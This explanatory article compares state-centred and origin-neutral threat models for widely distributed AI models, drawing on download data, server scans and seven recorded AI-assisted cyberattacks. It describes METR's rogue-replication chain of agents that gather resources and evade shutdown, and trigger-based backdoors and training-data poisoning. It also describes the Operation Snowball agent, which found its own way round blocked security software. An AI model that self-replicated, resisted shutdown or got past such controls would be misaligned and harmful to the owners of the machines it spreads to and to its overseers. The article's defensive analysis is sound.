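# Threat modelling for widely distributed AI models of any origin

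## What a threat model is and how AI models become widely distributed

Threat modelling is a method from computer security for working out in advance what could harm something of value, how the harm would happen and what would prevent it. Organisations use it to decide where to spend a limited security budget. Analysts can also apply it to AI models, but this is hard when thousands of people hold copies of a model, because the company that trained it, the person who runs it and the person it harms may never have dealt with one another and may fall under three different governments.

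### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an asset, meaning whatever needs protecting, a source of threat, meaning the person, group or accident that could harm it, and the steps by which the harm would happen. It also estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and lists countermeasures. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, describes the usual working order. The analyst fixes the boundary of the system, lists the assets inside it, traces how data moves, writes down threats and weaknesses, and then ranks the threats by severity and probability.

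The chapter uses a phone as an everyday example, where the asset is the personal information on it. A thief could take the phone, a rigged charging point could read the information, or the owner could install a fake app that copies messages. Some attacks work without the owner tapping anything. For most people, theft is far more likely than an attack of this kind, and a screen lock prevents much of the damage. A journalist under surveillance by an intelligence service would rank the threats differently and put effort into different countermeasures.

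Analysts usually start from the attacker, the asset or the system. In an attacker-centred model of the phone, they first ask who might want the data and what those people can do. In an asset-centred model, they first ask which data would hurt most to lose. In a system-centred model, they draw a diagram of the phone's parts and connections, then look for threats wherever data crosses from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. *AI Threats* takes the system-centred approach to AI services, marking the user's browser as low trust, the interface that receives requests as medium, and the model and its databases as high.

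The choice of starting point matters because each one misses something. A list of attackers leaves out any that the analysts didn't think of. An inventory of assets gives little information about how attackers could reach them, and a system diagram can reveal many weaknesses without showing who would want to exploit them. For AI, a state-centred threat model is attacker-centred because it starts from a hostile government, while an origin-neutral one starts from what a model can do and how it spreads, whoever built it. The system-centred method is also hard to apply to widely distributed models because its diagrams assume that one organisation owns the machines, and nobody can draw that boundary around a model stored on thousands of strangers' computers.

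### Models, agents and malware

A trained AI model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who has them can alter the model or run it to produce output, which is called inference. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. This is a narrower term than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

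A model alone only turns input into output. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act over many steps, such as running commands, sending messages or browsing. The harness is the ordinary software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. The developer is whoever trained the model, and the operator is whoever started the agent and gave it its task.

This section also uses some older terms from malware. A host is a machine that runs a program, in this case a copy of a model or its harness. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. A botnet is a set of compromised machines that act together, often on orders from a command server. A command server is the machine that the person in charge uses to send instructions and collect results.

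### How strangers come to run a model

Most copies of a model originate from published weights. Developers post these on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, which reported having more than 2 million public models and 13 million users by the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Users can download the files and run the model on their own hardware with a program such as Ollama, without ever contacting the developer.

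Many users download models from intermediaries rather than from the original developer. These intermediaries adapt, compress and repost models, and compression lets a model fit on a cheaper machine. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the final year, the reposting account lmstudio-community drew 16.4% of downloads, followed by the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6%.

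Some intermediaries also remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed reposts of them, about 2.4 for each original. These counts are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the pages and two pages can hold the same weights. Only 24% of the accounts that made these models also redistributed them, so a compressed copy has often passed through two other parties between the original developer and the user.

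Leaks and theft spread model weights without the developer's consent. In March 2023 The Verge reported that one of Meta's language models had leaked online. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, cites this case in its report on models with widely available weights. *AI Threats* treats model theft as a standard risk and identifies the gateway machine engineers use to reach the production system as a likely target. Download counts don't include copies that a thief keeps secret, so the figures below omit this route.

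Reselling access to a model distributes it without transferring its weights. 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, a marketplace that sells access to 144 models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others whose refusals have been removed. The developer of a closed model can still cut off a reseller, which it could not do after publishing the weights. But the developer's customer is the reseller, so the developer may not know who is sending the requests.

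### Downloads, derivatives and developers' countries

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest recent count of language models, tracking about 1,500 leading open models. Cumulative downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Chinese developers' models accounted for 1.15 billion, American ones for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. China had overtaken the United States in late July 2025. Hugging Face also ranked Chinese models first over the past year, with 41% of downloads.

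Other counts give the same ranking but very different shares. The Decoder, an AI news site, published a table of 2025 downloads that covers models in their first year after creation. Readers can compare it with the figures from Lambert and Brand and from Longpre and colleagues.

| Count | What it covers | China | United States | Individual users and online groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | Outside the sample |
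| The Decoder | Models in their first year, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 21.1% |
| Longpre and colleagues | All model types, models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 57.6% |

Much of the gap probably arises because the ranking in the bottom row credits downloads to the account that posted the file, so a compressed copy of a Chinese model on a hobbyist's page counts for the hobbyist. That row also includes image generators and counts each user at most once a day. The most important figure for a threat model is the 57.6% of those downloads that came from accounts the researchers could not assign to any one country, whatever the origin of the underlying model.

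A download is also weak evidence of use. Lambert and Brand count any request to the file server as a download, so automated software tests inflate the totals, especially for small models. Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of staff. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three quarters of the downloads they tracked, so most downloaded copies are much smaller than the strongest open models.

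Derivatives are modified versions of a published model. Their number is growing fastest for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its March 2026 report. A later Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day through the first seven months of 2026. An analyst cannot examine them all, but need not start from scratch with each one, because they share a small number of ancestors.

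### Model servers open to the internet

Scans of the internet come closer to measuring how many machines run models. Ollama has no built-in password check. Its standard installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting, or installing it in a software container in the usual way, can open it to anyone. A stranger can then run models on the owner's hardware and tell the server to download, copy or delete them.

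Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned all IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type of internet address, daily for a year in *Ollama in the Wild*. On the last day, 13 February 2026, 16,059 addresses responded as open Ollama servers, and 152,137 did so at least once during the year. About a quarter of these appeared on only one day, and the median address lasted five days, but one in ten appeared on 90 days or more.

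Headlines tend to use the larger, cumulative counts. The Hacker News (2026) reported 175,000 exposed hosts in 130 countries, a figure from *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys. That figure is a total over 293 days of scanning, and a persistent core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. A better starting estimate for the number of open servers available at a given moment is nearer 16,000, which includes only Ollama servers that a scanner can reach.

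China accounted for 29% of the daily sightings in the study by Xu and colleagues, the United States for 22%, Germany for 9% and France for 7%. A server's location is a poor guide to where its models come from. SentinelLABS found Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2 installed together on 40,694 hosts, the most common pairing of model families.

The number of these servers is clearer than the danger they pose. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often, smollm2:135m, is a 271-megabyte file, which is tiny by current standards. SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of hosts advertise tool use and rates this, combined with missing passwords, as the most serious risk it found. Advertising tool use is good evidence that the installed software can work with tools, but weaker evidence that the owner has connected any.

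### Why a published model cannot be recalled

According to NTIA, a developer who publishes a model's weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate use, because inference happens on hardware the developer does not control. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but people who already have the files can pass them on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users fetch pieces from one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

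Reposting makes deletion even less effective. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account responsible for 11% of the compressed reposts it had counted disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. This did not remove copies in other accounts, in Ollama's separate library or on people's own disks. Licence terms are little more effective than deletion. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

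A developer could still publish a safer version and ask everyone to switch, but the record of software updates suggests that few people would. Xu and colleagues tracked servers running Ollama versions affected by any of five security flaws that already had fixes. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses had upgraded. Between 30% and 65% no longer appeared in the scans, and new servers with old versions kept appearing. The server owners had a reason to upgrade because the flaws were in their own machines, which is not true of people who chose a model because it lacks safeguards.

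Release is irreversible, but intervening afterwards can still help. Large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA notes, and legal demands can be addressed to the operators. Taking down a popular page also makes a model harder to find, which may matter for casual users. Neither measure affects a small model already on a private laptop.

### Spread by people and self-spread

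In every route so far, people spread the model. One person uploads the files, another chooses to download them, and a third may pay for the hardware, so the spread slows if interest fades.

A self-spreading system, or replicator, distributes itself. It finds a new host and sets up a working copy there, which can then repeat the process. This can happen without the host owner's consent or knowledge, and the original operator may no longer be able to stop it. How fast the system spreads depends on how many working copies each copy makes before someone removes it, and analysts treat computer worms the same way. Popularity matters much less, so a model with few downloads could still spread widely if it were good at copying itself.

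Each form of spread can contribute to the other. A replicator that needs weights can download them from a public site like any other user, and a person can publish a replicator's harness for others to run.

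## Choosing where to start: the hostile state or the model

Analysts can begin a threat model for a widely distributed AI model with a hostile government or with the AI model itself, whatever its origin. The two approaches overlap later on, but the choice affects which evidence analysts collect and which countermeasures they pay for.

### The case for starting with a hostile state

A government can put more money, people and legal cover behind an attack than any other opponent. Because its officials have goals and follow orders, analysts can use its interests and past conduct to help predict its next move, and other governments can threaten it or bargain with it. In AI, the main worries are that a hostile government will steal model weights, plant flaws in the models its country exports, or use AI to gain a military lead.

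Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of an expensive training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the weights may reveal. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, and sorted operations into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC). A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduced the definitions of these tiers.

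| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders, who have less money but better access |
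| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for the three lower tiers of attacker but feasible for at least one of the upper two. A developer that prepares only for criminals therefore leaves openings that a state can use. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, public cases understate the threat, but outsiders can do little to check the claim. The experts disagreed more about the two upper tiers than about the lower three.

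Weaker attackers matter even in this setting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts about the theft of research know-how, and the experts rated some methods as feasible at every tier, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and deceiving staff. An analyst who thinks only about elite state hackers could overlook these methods.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is concerned with the military lead. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and warns that progress towards it could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. It proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner a decisive advantage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations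 in ASI Deterrence* summarises the means of sabotage as cyberattacks on data centres and strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs.

Some critics doubt that any state could get far enough ahead to justify this, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a short lead could become decisive if one state fully automated its AI research. It also argues that sabotage is feasible, because training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres whose size and heat make them hard to put underground.

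It is less clear whether the threat would change a government's behaviour. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues object that a government loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the government would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if this protection made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the standoff would become much less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this and advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Their advice is hard to reconcile with RAND's, since some measures that protect weights from thieves would also keep saboteurs out.

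MAIM is of little use once a model is in wide circulation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it can work without attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can prove who carried it out. But it needs a project to sabotage. An attack on a data centre could delay the next version of a published model, though every existing copy would keep working. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats rogue actors with access to AI hackers and AI virologists as a separate danger, and proposes nonproliferation to keep those capabilities from them.

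### What tests of Chinese models measure

A state-centred analyst needs to know how good a rival's models are. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests them. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while DeepSeek scored an estimated 32%, based on a subset of the puzzles.

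The benchmarks DeepSeek chose made its model look equal to American models released only about two months earlier. But its technical paper put the gap at three to six months, as CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, points out. CAISI's figure is probably the most useful, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some private ones, which developers cannot easily train for. It still covers only models that CAISI could obtain, and a government could keep a stronger one secret.

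Capability scores do not show whether a model has planted flaws. A planted flaw, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only in response to a chosen trigger. A coding model might write secure software for most customers but insert a weakness when the code mentions a particular ministry. A tester who does not know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary tasks and see nothing wrong. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but did not include a search for backdoors.

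There is better evidence of bias. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found heavy censorship in Chinese, at rates similar to the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A developer's country can therefore affect a model's answers, and a buyer who tests in only one language could miss the effect. But any Chinese speaker can observe this censorship, which makes it very different from hidden sabotage.

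CAISI also found security problems in an earlier comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models trailed in security, performance and cost. Poor security is a good reason to keep a model away from sensitive work, but it is weak evidence of intent, because a rushed developer could produce the same result without a government order.

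Planted flaws can also come from outside the company that built the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report concern among security staff at leading AI companies that an adversary could poison training data so that a deployed model leaks secrets when triggered. A hostile state could in principle do this to an American model, and an analyst who checks only the developer's nationality would not look for it.

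### The case for starting with the model

An origin-neutral analyst begins by asking what the model can do, how it can spread, and how many machines could run it. The analyst leaves the builder and the motive unspecified until there is evidence for them, so work can begin when nobody knows who is responsible, which is common with published weights.

RAND's tiers help least with published weights, because an attacker can download them. RAND excluded such models from its study, reasoning that securing particular copies of a model has no value once it is public. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that attacks are difficult to trace to a particular model, because users of such a model can disable watermarks (hidden marks meant to identify AI output) and leave no record with the developer. For these reasons De Gregorio would control specific dangerous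 capabilities and leave the rest of the model unrestricted.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an influential argument of this kind in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". It describes a chain of steps:

1. A capable model gets out of its developer's control, for example because someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.
2. Agents running on the model obtain money and computing power without a human in charge, and use them to run more copies.
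3. The copies spread across enough hidden machines to survive attempts to shut them down.
4. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

The chain applies to a model from any country, whether its release was deliberate, careless or criminal. It helps defenders because breaking any one link stops the later ones. It also shows how much has to go right for the agents, which must find resources, keep working towards a goal and avoid shutdown, all without help.

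METR later gave rogue replication a lower priority than other threats. There is a reasonable case for this, because a criminal using the same model can supply whatever skills the model lacks. The criminal can open a bank account or restart a crashed server, while an independent agent has to manage these things alone. A model is therefore likely to be dangerous as a tool for people before it can sustain itself without their help. This argument is about which danger comes sooner and doesn't settle how bad rogue replication would be.

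Since 2024, models have become much better at breaking into computers, one of the abilities the chain relies on. An earlier RAND study gave people AI assistance with hacking tasks and found no statistically significant benefit. Participants almost never completed the harder tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made cyberattacks much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. RAND's tiers rest on the assumption that skill comes with money and staff, which is weaker if a novice can get much of the skill from an agent.

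Open-weight models have improved as well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on a newer Moonshot AI model shortly before the planned release of its weights. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, and the institutes estimated that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the offensive work.

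One success in ten matters more for a widely distributed model than for a single attacker, because thousands of operators can each try many times. But the simulated network was built with a route through it and had no defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 can therefore attack small, weakly defended networks, but the tests did not cover earning money, setting up new copies or surviving a shutdown attempt.

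These results also show what an analyst gains by testing a model's behaviour regardless of its origin. De Gregorio cites an evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, correctly answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about offensive hacking. A high score shows knowledge, but a model can answer questions about a technique without being able to carry out an attack that uses it.

The origin-neutral approach gives little help in deciding which targets matter. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can also break into a bakery's, and a list of everything it could do quickly becomes too long to use. Knowing who is behind an attack and what they want can shorten that list considerably.

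### One statement with both concerns

In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a statement on open-weight models that starts from both the hostile state and the model. US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and Amodei denied critics' accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes him as trying to make a narrow distinction between opposing a ban and supporting tougher controls on the most powerful systems.

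In the text on Anthropic's website, Amodei's primary concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He calls the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat but does not limit this concern to China. He thinks whether the weights are open is irrelevant to this danger, since the worst model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the army and security services.

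His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but that it "does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else".

The two concerns lead to different policies. To limit authoritarian governments, his primary concern, Amodei would restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To limit misuse, his secondary concern, he would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government,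 whose access to advanced chips he would restrict, would have to take part.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with open ones, which is a reason to treat his comments on the risks of open models with some caution. But his main distinction does not depend on trusting him. A secret military model is dangerous even though it isn't distributed, and no hostile government needs to be involved for a published model to be dangerous.

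### How the two starting points compare

| | State-centred | Origin-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A government and the people working for it | A model, its harness and the machines it can run on |
| Assumed intent | Strategic: espionage, sabotage or military advantage | None at first; the cause could be a crime, an accident or an agent without an operator |
| Whether deterrence works | Sometimes, if the government has something to lose and believes the threat | Not against a running copy; sometimes against a human operator whom investigators can find |
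| What evidence counts | Intelligence on aims and resources, choice of victims, links to known groups, signs of planted flaws | Capability tests, observed copying, exposed hosts, survival after removal attempts |
| What analysts can miss | Criminals, accidents, friendly countries' models and attacks without an operator | Secret models, hidden triggers, and an operator's reasons for choosing particular victims |

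An analyst who starts from a list of hostile foreign states can also overlook the government at home. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on home soil.

### An invented case

Suppose a university technician notices an unfamiliar program using the graphics processors in a laboratory. Security companies then find it on 6,000 hacked machines in 40 countries, all of which had the same unpatched flaw. Most belong to small businesses and universities, but two belong to defence contractors. The program is a harness running an altered copy of a capable open-weight model from a Chinese company. Nobody knows who started the program or whether anyone still controls it.

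A state-centred analyst would notice the defence contractors and the Chinese model. They would advise telling the intelligence services and keeping the discovery quiet, so that investigators can watch the contractors' machines for instructions from a command server. Specialists would search the original model for planted flaws, and diplomats would prepare for a possible confrontation with China.

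An origin-neutral analyst would notice the shared flaw and advise publishing a warning immediately, so that owners everywhere can patch their machines and look for the program. Researchers would run a captured copy on an isolated network to learn what it can do and whether it sets up new copies without orders. If each new copy downloads its weights from a public site, they would also ask the site to block the file.

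The analysts can do much of this work at the same time, but they disagree about secrecy. Publishing a warning could alert a spy, who would then delete the evidence, while staying silent would give the program more time to reach new machines. They also measure success differently, since one wants to identify and stop the responsible government and the other wants to reduce the number of working copies.

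The model's Chinese origin is weak evidence of a Chinese state operator. Chinese models made up 56% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, so a criminal in any country could easily have chosen one. As a rough calculation, if a Chinese state operator would always use a Chinese model and everyone else would do so 56% of the time, learning that the model is Chinese would multiply the odds of a Chinese state operator by 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Odds of 1 to 9 would rise to about 1 to 5, which is enough to justify investigating but far too low for an accusation.

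The infections at the two defence contractors are also weak evidence, because a program that attacks every machine with a common flaw will hit some sensitive targets by chance. The evidence would be much stronger if the copies on those two machines were searching for weapons designs while the others only spread. That would justify some secrecy, at least about those machines. If the copies kept spreading after investigators cut them off from every outside server, that would be a reason to publish quickly, since watching for orders would achieve little.

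### When each is the better start

The origin-neutral approach is the better default for a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can operate the model and defenders have to patch the same flaws whoever the operator is. The approach also suits hospitals, water companies and other organisations that cannot investigate a foreign government, and it is the only workable starting point for an agent that no longer has an operator.

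The state-centred approach is better for a developer guarding unreleased weights, because the developer has to decide which of RAND's tiers to defend against, and the cost rises steeply towards the top tier. It is also better for officials deciding on chip exports, and for anyone protecting military or diplomatic secrets, where the likely attackers are few and their aims are fairly well known.

Supporters of the state-centred approach can fairly reply that states remain the best-resourced operators, even when everyone has the same model. An OC5 team could combine an open-weight model with undisclosed software flaws, human spies and access to telephone networks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that cyber operations have rarely had broad, sustained effects, partly because attackers struggled to assemble enough experts. If agents can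 do some of the experts' work, states will benefit as well as novices. Testing the model alone would therefore underestimate what a state could do with it. An origin-neutral analyst can allow for this by asking what each tier of operator could do with the model, from a hobbyist with $1,000 to a government with $1 billion.

Planted flaws are a stronger objection, because they do depend on who built the model. No capability test can rule out a hidden trigger, so an analyst needs to know who trained the model, what data they used, and who altered it afterwards. A buyer should ask these questions before using any model for sensitive work, and should also ask who reposted it, since anyone who altered or reposted a copy could have added a flaw.

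## Checking that choice against recorded attacks

Analysts who focus on states sometimes assume that a model's country of origin indicates who is using it. Security researchers have now published reports of enough attacks involving AI models to test this roughly, by comparing each developer's country with separate evidence about who used the model.

### Seven recorded cases

LAMEHUG is the earliest known malware with a built-in connection to an AI model, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025 and linked it to a phishing campaign. LAMEHUG got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, through an API on Hugging Face, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself*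 (2026). The operator was reportedly a Russian state group.

Two months later Anthropic detected an espionage campaign it labelled GTG-1002. The operator was probably a Chinese state group, and it used an American model, Anthropic's Claude, against about 30 targets. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI agents carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

ToxNetV2 is a botnet of Linux machines that Joe Security discovered in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Новый Linux-ботнет ToxNetV2 доверил управление сервером языковой модели*, describes how its controller sends data about the infected machines to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The controller turns some of the model's recommendations into commands and queues them. It can carry out some harmless operations automatically, but commands with serious consequences wait for an operator's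 approval. ToxNetV2 also spreads by itself through old flaws in routers and other equipment, using code that is separate from the AI component.

In November 2026 Google reported on an exposed server that held a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several leading commercial models and others running locally. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the system compares a web application's code before and after a security fix, identifies the flaw, then writes and launches an attack. One of its files contained comments in Russian, and the victims suggested an interest in French websites.

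An October 2026 report from the security company Symantec is harder to assess. It describes an agent that looks for AI models left open to the internet and uses them to plan attacks. Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy imitating an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their full instructions. These allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) quotes the same report and agrees on the main details, but adds that the honeypot never ran the attackers' tools. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* says the researchers had no evidence that the agent had been used in real large-scale attacks.

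The capture is good evidence that someone built this agent and tried to use it, but weak evidence that it can complete an attack. The general method has independent support, though. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that another company, Zenity Labs, saw three operators take over exposed model servers between March and May, and one of them used a server against a French auction site.

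The remaining two cases are Operation Snowball, an attack on a European telecommunications company, and CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that consults four AI models.

| Case | Model and developer's country | Operator | Victim | Degree of autonomy | How the facts became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, China | Reportedly a Russian state group | Targets of a phishing campaign | Partial: the model supplied commands | CERT-UA reported the campaign |
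| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Claude, United States | Probably a Chinese state group | About 30 organisations | High: 80–90% of tactical work | Anthropic detected misuse of its own model |
| ToxNetV2, August 2026 | GLM-5.2, China | Unidentified | None named | Low: a person approves serious commands | Joe Security analysed the malware |
| CLOSEDQUORUM, September 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen, China; Mistral, France; Gemini, United States | Unidentified; developer has links to card-fraud forums | None confirmed | High by design, but nobody has seen it run in full | Cisco Talos searched for malware with traces of AI use |
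| Agent seeking exposed models, October 2026 | Whatever model the exposed server offers | Unidentified | None confirmed | High by design: up to 100,000 steps | Symantec's honeypot captured the instructions |
| Operation Snowball, November 2026 | DeepSeek Flash, China | Chinese-speaking person; no state link established | European telecommunications company and organisations it hosts | High: the operator set targets and checked progress | Malbear Labs found an open directory |
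| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Several models, not named | Unidentified; notes in Russian | Apparently French media, entertainment and education websites | High: no person between finding a flaw and attacking | Google studied an exposed server |

### Comparing the model's country with the operator's

Only three of the seven cases allow a direct comparison between the model's country and the operator's. The two differ in LAMEHUG and GTG-1002, and they probably match in Operation Snowball, where the operator wrote in Chinese. In the other four cases, the operator is unidentified, the models come from several countries, or both. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the countries match, but the two mismatches show that a model's country does not always reveal the operator's.

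They also weaken the calculation for the invented attack on the university laboratory. That calculation assumed that a Chinese state operator would always use a Chinese model, and GTG-1002 is a counterexample. If such operators chose Chinese models 70% of the time, an invented figure, the discovery of a Chinese model would multiply the odds by 0.70/0.56, or 1.25, instead of 1.8. Odds of 1 to 9 would then rise only to about 1 to 7. If they chose Chinese models 56% of the time, like everyone else, the discovery would not change the odds.

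Another way to test the assumption is to look at a single model's users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations using Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator's activity was consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Others included Chinese-speaking operators (two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan), a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, and criminals with suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* similarly describes a lone Russian-speaking fraudster who used Google's Gemini to deceive Americans.

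Attackers seem to choose models for practical reasons. CybersecAsia describes one who probably picked DeepSeek for its weaker safety controls and because the software used to reach it added no restrictions. The same attacker also experimented with four other Chinese model families and made limited use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An investigator who recovered only some of the attacker's files could have named a different country as the models' origin. The agent that Symantec described gives an attacker even less choice, because it uses whatever model a careless server owner has installed.

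The developer's country is also a poor guide to who can intervene. ToxNetV2 accessed its Chinese model through a platform run by the American company Nvidia, and LAMEHUG accessed Qwen through Hugging Face. In both cases, a company other than the developer could cut off access.

A careful state-centred analyst would reply that victims and methods are better evidence of who the attacker is than the choice of model. Anthropic identified the suspected Russian state group partly from its targets, which included Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. But targets can mislead. The Hunan group's automated systems surveyed foreign governments, while its members' hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. Skill has also become a weaker clue. According to Anthropic, a hacktivist, various criminals and a state operator each sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people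 a year earlier. This makes RAND's tiers less useful for inferring who carried out an attack.

### How little the operator did in Operation Snowball

Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, published its account of Operation Snowball on 8 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an agent running on DeepSeek Flash had spent more than two weeks attacking the telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. Malbear recovered more than 70 session transcripts, so its researchers could compare what the operator typed with what the agent did.

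The operator typed little. Some messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop". Others told the agent which part of the network to attack, put three internal machines off limits or followed up on its list of weaknesses. The agent got in through a flaw in the company's Cisco software that Cisco had fixed in August, then used two much older flaws to reach more machines. When security software blocked one attempt, the agent tried a different approach without direction. When the tool it used to carry traffic through the network was blocked, it wrote a replacement.

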